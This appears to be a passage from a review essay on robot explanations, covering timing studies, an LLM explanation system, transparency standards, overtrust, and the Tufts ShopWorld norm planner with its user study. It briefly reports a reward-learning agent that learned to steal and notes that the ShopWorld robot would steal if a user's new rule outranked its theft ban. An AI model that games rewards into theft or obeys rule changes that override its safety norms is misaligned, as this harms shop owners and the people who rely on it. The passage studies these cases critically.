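In *Levels of explanation*, Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024) tested short messages under a time limit. Sixty students steered a robot around obstacles in a mock clinic, and half of them had 70 seconds for each obstacle. The robot either gave the whole route in one message ("Turn left, then turn right and then right again and finally turn left") or split it into four or eight instructions, giving each one after the student had finished the previous one.

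Under time pressure, four and eight instructions worked about equally well, although the researchers had expected four to work best. The single message did worse on every measure, including collisions, wrong movements and the time taken. Without the time limit, eight instructions led to fewer collisions and wrong movements than four.

So the message that was quickest to say took people longer overall. The messages differed in more than length, because students who heard the single message had to remember four turns, while the others heard each instruction when they needed it. The messages also gave directions rather than reasons. Even so, the result supports giving information in small pieces, as Arnold and colleagues propose, although unlike in their proposal, this robot gave the next piece without waiting for a question.

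### When the answer takes a minute

To explain in time, a robot must produce its answer quickly enough. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, with a language model. The robot helps a person inspect computer drive cases. The ontology-based part of the system compares two past runs of the job by cost, duration and number of tasks, and the language model turns the comparison into readable English.

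The researchers informally measured how long it took to generate an explanation on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and found it took about 10 to 20 seconds. Explanations at the two more detailed settings averaged 105 and 132 words, which the researchers estimate would take 42 and 55 seconds to speak. Generating and hearing one would therefore take about a minute, which would suit a review at the end of a shift but would be far too slow for Guebara.

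Both delays can shrink. The researchers regard generation time as an engineering problem and expect lighter models would reduce it. When a user asked for a shorter version, the detailed explanations fell to just over 60 words. But length was not fully under control, and one explanation ran to 941 words, or more than six minutes of speech.

Accuracy is a more serious worry. The researchers checked that the language model had kept the original meaning by measuring how much the wording of the two texts overlapped. "Plan A is cheaper than Plan B" and "Plan B is cheaper than Plan A" would match perfectly on that measure. The researchers have shown that a language model can make a robot's records much shorter and easier to read, but they would need a different check to show that the records remain accurate.

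### Explaining together and explaining on demand

Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues ask for more interaction than Arnold and colleagues do. In *Explanation as a Social Practice* (2021), they argue that the explainer and the explainee build an explanation together. The explainer watches for signs of understanding or confusion and adjusts as it goes. The explainee's reactions help determine what needs explaining.

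Arnold and colleagues come close to Rohlfing's view when they call explanation "an interactive achievement", but in their system the person chooses the questions and the robot answers them without checking whether the person has understood. A robot built on Rohlfing's view might notice Guebara crouching in front of the camera, infer that she had misunderstood, and correct her without being asked.

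This would make explanations more useful, but it would not guarantee their accuracy, because two parties can agree on a false account. The two views are compatible if the listener helps decide which facts the robot reports and in how much detail, while the robot's actual decision determines what those facts are.

Engineers can also use IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, as a benchmark. It grades transparency from 0 to 5, with separate scales for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. Whoever specifies the system chooses the level it should meet. On the scale for users, level 3 requires a function that briefly and immediately explains what the system has just done. Level 4 adds answers about what the system would do in a given situation.

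Those two levels resemble the short answers and hypothetical questions that Arnold and colleagues want. But both levels belong to the scale for users, and Guebara was a bystander, the kind of listener Arnold and colleagues are most concerned with.

### Quick answers and overtrust

A robot that explains itself promptly and fluently may lead people to rely on it too much. Arnold and colleagues mention this danger only briefly, saying that explanation should support accountability without causing "overtrust".

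The failure study gives some reason for concern. The robot ran into trouble in every video, yet average trust out of 7 was 3.66 when it gave no reason, 4.08 for the reactive version and 4.47 for the proactive one. The no-reason and reactive versions ran the same task software and failed in the same way, so the difference in trust between them came from the explanation alone. The proactive version may deserve more trust because it spots trouble early. LeMasurier and colleagues treat higher trust as a reason to adopt proactive systems. Du and colleagues are more careful, noting that trust can exceed what the automation can do.

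Speech itself may add to the problem. Ross Knepper, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told NBC News that people's expectations of a robot change dramatically as soon as it talks. So even an honest sentence, if spoken fluently, could suggest abilities that the robot lacks.

The best reply to the objection is that an accurate explanation can also lower trust. The explanation "This button calls Knightscope, not the police" would rightly have made Guebara rely on the robot less. A fair test would measure whether people rely on a robot more when it can do the job than when it cannot, which an average trust score does not show.

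Operators may not want such honesty. A Knightscope executive, Stacey Stephens, confirmed that the public's uncertainty about what the robots can do helps them deter crime. It also reassured people in the park, where a snack bar worker said visitors felt secure enough to leave their children. If the robot explained its limits accurately, parents would know not to rely on it, but anyone planning a theft would also learn those limits.

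## A robot that answers "why" questions: the ShopWorld system and its test

A robot can give its real reasons in conversation only if its decisions come from something it can put into words. As a first step, Arnold and colleagues present a system that Kasenberg developed with Scheutz and others at Tufts. It controls a robot in ShopWorld, a small simulated shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both but has given it enough money for only one. The robot can pick up an item, put it down, buy it or leave the shop, even with items it hasn't paid for.

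In 2017 the group used a similar shop to show how a machine that learns from rewards could learn to steal. The new robot starts with explicit rules, and a user can ask it afterwards why it came home with only one item.

### Two rules and their ranking

The robot's rules are in Violation Enumeration Language, an extension of temporal logic. Ordinary linear temporal logic has four operators: X ("at the next step"), G ("now and at every later step"), F ("now or at some later step") and U ("until"). The extension adds objects, so that a rule can cover "some item" or "every item", and it lets the robot count the items for which a rule fails. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the two rules are:

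- **Take items home:** for each item x, F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore)
- **Do not shoplift:** for each item x, G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

The first requires the robot to be outside the shop holding x at some point. The second forbids it from ever being outside holding an x it has not bought.

The system accepts only rules that are *safe* or *co-safe*. A rule is safe if a finite number of steps is enough to confirm any violation, as with shoplifting. It is co-safe if a finite number of steps is enough to confirm that the robot has satisfied it, as with taking an item home. A rule to hold some item again and again forever is neither, because no finite number of steps could confirm that the robot had violated or satisfied it.

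Each rule also has a priority and a weight. The robot will break a lower-priority rule any number of times to avoid breaking a higher-priority rule once. Arnold and colleagues give the analogy that nobody would kill a party guest to avoid forgetting any number of names. Between rules of equal priority, the robot prefers *k*₁ violations of a rule with weight *w*₁ to *k*₂ violations of a rule with weight *w*₂ if and only if *k*₁*w*₁ < *k*₂*w*₂.

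In ShopWorld the ban on shoplifting has the higher priority. The last column of the table shows what happens if both rules have the same priority instead, with a weight of 3 for taking items home and 1 for not shoplifting.

| What the robot does | Items not taken home | Items stolen | Cost at equal priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys one item and leaves the other | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Buys one item and steals the other | 0 | 1 | 1 |
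| Steals both | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves with nothing | 2 | 0 | 6 |

With the original priorities, the robot first compares how many thefts each option involves. Neither buying one item nor leaving with nothing involves theft, and buying one item does better on the other rule, so the robot buys one item and steals nothing. At equal priority with weights of 3 and 1, buying one item and stealing the other has the lowest penalty. Even with equal weights, buying one item without stealing would tie with a single theft at a penalty of 1, and the planner could choose either.

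The robot's honesty therefore depends on the ranking as much as on the rule. When a user asks what rules it follows, the robot lists both rules without saying which is more important. It would give the same list if it were set up to steal, so the user has to ask further questions to find out which way it is set up.

### Planning with the rules

*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes how the robot turns its rules into a plan. The software builds a rule-tracking machine for each rule and each item. The machine for shoplifting the watch, for example, starts in a "not broken" state and switches permanently to "broken" if the robot is ever outside with an unpaid watch. The planner then combines the state of the shop with the states of all these machines, so each combined state records where things are and which rules the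 robot has broken or satisfied so far.

The planner can use ordinary rewards on these combined states. The robot gains a point for each item it takes home and loses one for each item it steals, and the planner compares the totals by priority and then by weight. It uses value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves an estimate of the best result the robot can reach from each state. The resulting plan is to pick up one item, buy it and leave. Either item would do, and the example assumes the robot chooses the glasses.

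So the system does use rewards, and it adds history to the state, which was the obvious reply to the laboratory's earlier case against reward learning. But here the rule determines which history to store. Someone still has to know the norm to write it down, so the method doesn't make norms easier to discover. But a person who objects to a reward can trace it to a readable rule and change the rule.

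### Three answers to "why?"

The system also translates a user's question into temporal logic. "Why didn't you buy anything?" becomes the question of why the formula ∀x.G¬bought(x) was true of the robot's *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions it went through. The formula means that for every item x, the robot never bought x. The system then looks for one of three answers.

It first checks whether the property is true. This one is false, so the robot corrects the user by replying that it bought the glasses.

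If the property is true, the system checks whether the robot could have made it false. "Why didn't you buy everything?" becomes ∃x.G¬bought(x), meaning that there is some item the robot never bought. The robot has money for only one item, so the property is true on every possible trajectory, and the robot replies that buying everything was impossible.

If an alternative exists, the system looks for the best one. It translates "Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" into ∃x.G¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x)). It then adds the negation of this property as a temporary rule, ranks it above all the others and plans again to find the trajectory that best satisfies the robot's usual rules while getting both items out of the shop. The robot compares this trajectory with what it did and replies that it could have left with everything, but only by breaking more important rules.

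The user can then ask for details. The robot explains that it would have picked up both items, bought only the watch and left with both. It says that taking the glasses without buying them is worse than leaving without the watch.

This alternative is odd because the robot actually bought the glasses. A person would more naturally say, "I would have had to steal the watch." The two thefts score the same, so the planner does not favour the one closer to what happened. Arnold and colleagues call the chosen alternative the most conservative one possible, but they measure this by the rules it breaks, not by how much it changes the robot's actions. Breaking ties in favour of the actions the robot actually took would give listeners a simpler comparison.

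### Changing the rules in conversation

In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) let users change the robot's rules as well as ask about them. A user can ask the robot to suppose that it did not have to leave with everything. The robot answers that it would then simply have left the shop, without breaking any rules. If the user likes the result, they can say "make it so" to make the change real. They can also add a rule with "you must" or remove one with "you may".

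This helps with accountability, since a person who disagrees with the robot's reasons can correct them on the spot. But Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the system automatically ranks a new rule above the old ones. An owner who impatiently told the robot, "You must leave the store while holding everything," would put that order above the ban on theft, and the robot would steal on its next trip. The system also has no protection against malicious users. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted people remove rules and making some moral rules permanent.

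New rules can also distort the robot's explanations of past actions. In one example dialogue, the user tells the robot after its trip that it must not leave the store, then asks what rules it broke. The robot includes having left the store, although it had no such rule when it left. Its answer is correct under the current rules but misleading about how it decided what to do. To avoid this, the robot would need to distinguish the rules it had then from those it has now.

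### How well it meets its authors' standard

Arnold and colleagues want a robot to report its real reasons, but ShopWorld's robot works out its alternative only after someone asks, and it may never have considered that exact alternative as a plan. They write that the comparison "well approximates" the robot's reasoning, which is awkward because their article criticises other methods for approximating.

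Still, the explanation uses the rules and the ranking that produced the action. If someone changed the ranking, both the robot's plans and its explanations would change. Because the planner finds the best trajectory, no way of leaving with both items would have satisfied the rules better. The system therefore meets the accuracy standard for its reasons, even though it constructs the illustration later.

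It departs from the standard in a smaller way when it puts its rules into English. The robot's task is to leave with as many items as possible, but it tells users that it must leave "while holding everything". Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues chose this wording to keep the sentences simple (*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, 2019). As a result, the robot reports that it broke a rule by leaving the watch behind. The robot's owner, who gave it money for one item, might reasonably think it had done all it could.

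The system is weakest at explaining causes. When the robot says that buying everything was impossible, it doesn't mention that it lacked the money, because the system cannot work out why something is impossible. If the patrol robot in the park had used this system and someone had asked why it didn't call the police, it could have said that calling them was impossible, but not that its button was connected to Knightscope.

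Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related problem, in which a robot receives a request that both breaks a norm and exceeds its abilities. They varied how serious each violation was and asked people which response they preferred. The results suggest that a robot refusing a command should consistently mention the norm and, in some contexts, the limit on its abilities. For ShopWorld, a good answer might be "I had money for only one, and I don't steal." The robot can say that it doesn't steal if the user asks the right question, but it can never say that it had money for only one.

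When the choice was arbitrary, the robot's answer can be accurate but unhelpful. If a user asks why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. It would be clearer to say that either item would have been acceptable.

### The 2019 study

To test whether people understood the robot, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and got usable data from 89. Each participant read five transcripts of conversations with the robot. One group read the system's normal answers. A second read the same content in wording much closer to the logic, such as "always not leave the store and holding the glasses". A third read vague answers that the researchers had written by hand, such as "The alternative was impossible."

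Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. In the table, F compares the differences between the groups with the differences within them, and the effect size is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the type of answer. The last two columns compare the normal answers with each of the other types.

| Statement | F(2, 86) | Effect size (partial η²) | Normal vs literal wording | Normal vs vague answers |
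|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | 14.26 | .25 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | 16.82 | .28 | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| I trust its ability to obey norms in a principled way | 5.70 | .12 | p = .004 | p = .060 |

The normal answers did better on both measures of understanding. On trust, they clearly beat the literal wording, but their difference from the vague answers was not significant at the usual .05 level. Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the study had confirmed their prediction about trust, which covered both comparisons. They corrected this in their 2020 paper, reporting an advantage in trust over only one of the two alternatives.

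In the 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues explain that all three versions used the same underlying explanation algorithm and differed mainly in how they put the results into English. The study therefore supports the usefulness of the translation into English, but not of the algorithm itself. Even the support for the translation is limited, because it was compared with very clumsy literal wording.

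The ratings also don't show whether participants understood the robot, since people can feel that they understand a decision and still be wrong about it. The researchers could have tested this by asking what the robot would do with enough money for both items, or whether it would steal if both rules had equal priority. No group read fluent but false explanations, which might have scored just as well, so the study doesn't show whether people can tell an accurate explanation from an invented one.

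The study did not measure response time either, since participants read finished transcripts, so the "in time" part of the argument remains untested. The first answer is the slowest because a "why" question may require the system to solve two new planning problems, one to see whether an alternative exists and another to find the best one. The system then stores the result so that it can answer follow-up questions without planning again, but a person in a hurry may need the first answer most.

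### From the simulated shop to a real one

The running time grows exponentially with the number of rules. Two rules and two items need four tracking machines, which can be in up to 16 combinations of states. With ten items, the same two rules would need 20 machines and up to about a million combinations for each possible arrangement of the shop, though many of these could never occur. In the slides for their 2020 conference talk, Kasenberg and colleagues described the planner as "impractical for nontrivial domains".

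The explanation method also assumes that every action has only one possible result and that the robot has an exact model of its world. In a real shop, the payment might fail or the watch might slip from the robot's gripper. The planner can handle chance, but the explanation method relies on a single alternative trajectory, and with uncertain results the same plan could lead to many. Under these assumptions, if the ShopWorld robot dropped something, it also could not tell whether it had fumbled or had a mistaken belief.

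*Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026), a short conference paper from outside the laboratory, addresses this gap. It discusses explanations that trace a robot's behaviour to causes in a sequence of decisions while allowing for noise and uncertainty.

Users also have to phrase their questions in particular ways, which a stranger would not know, and the robot has no model of what the listener already understands. It can discuss only simple rules about what must always, never or eventually happen, because its English component cannot handle a rule with several linked steps in time. The laboratory argues for temporal logic using norms that depend on earlier events, such as the one about a patient's consent. The formal language can express these norms, but the robot could not discuss them.

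Mistakes in translation can be hard to spot. The 2020 paper's formula for "Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" begins with "for every item" instead of "for some item". The formula literally means "Why did you leave the store with nothing?", and the correct response would be that the robot left with the glasses. This is probably a slip, since the 2021 article has the right formula. A working robot that made a similar error would accurately answer a different question from the one it was asked.

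A language model, like the one Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues use in their system, could make the conversation more flexible. The robot could keep its explicit rules and planner and use the model only to interpret questions and phrase answers, provided the model preserved the meaning of both.

The Tufts laboratory's test cases for language models, which Abrams and colleagues had people validate, are relevant to the first of those directions. A robot may need to grasp unstated norms to understand a stranger's question, but it still couldn't answer truthfully without a record of its own decision.
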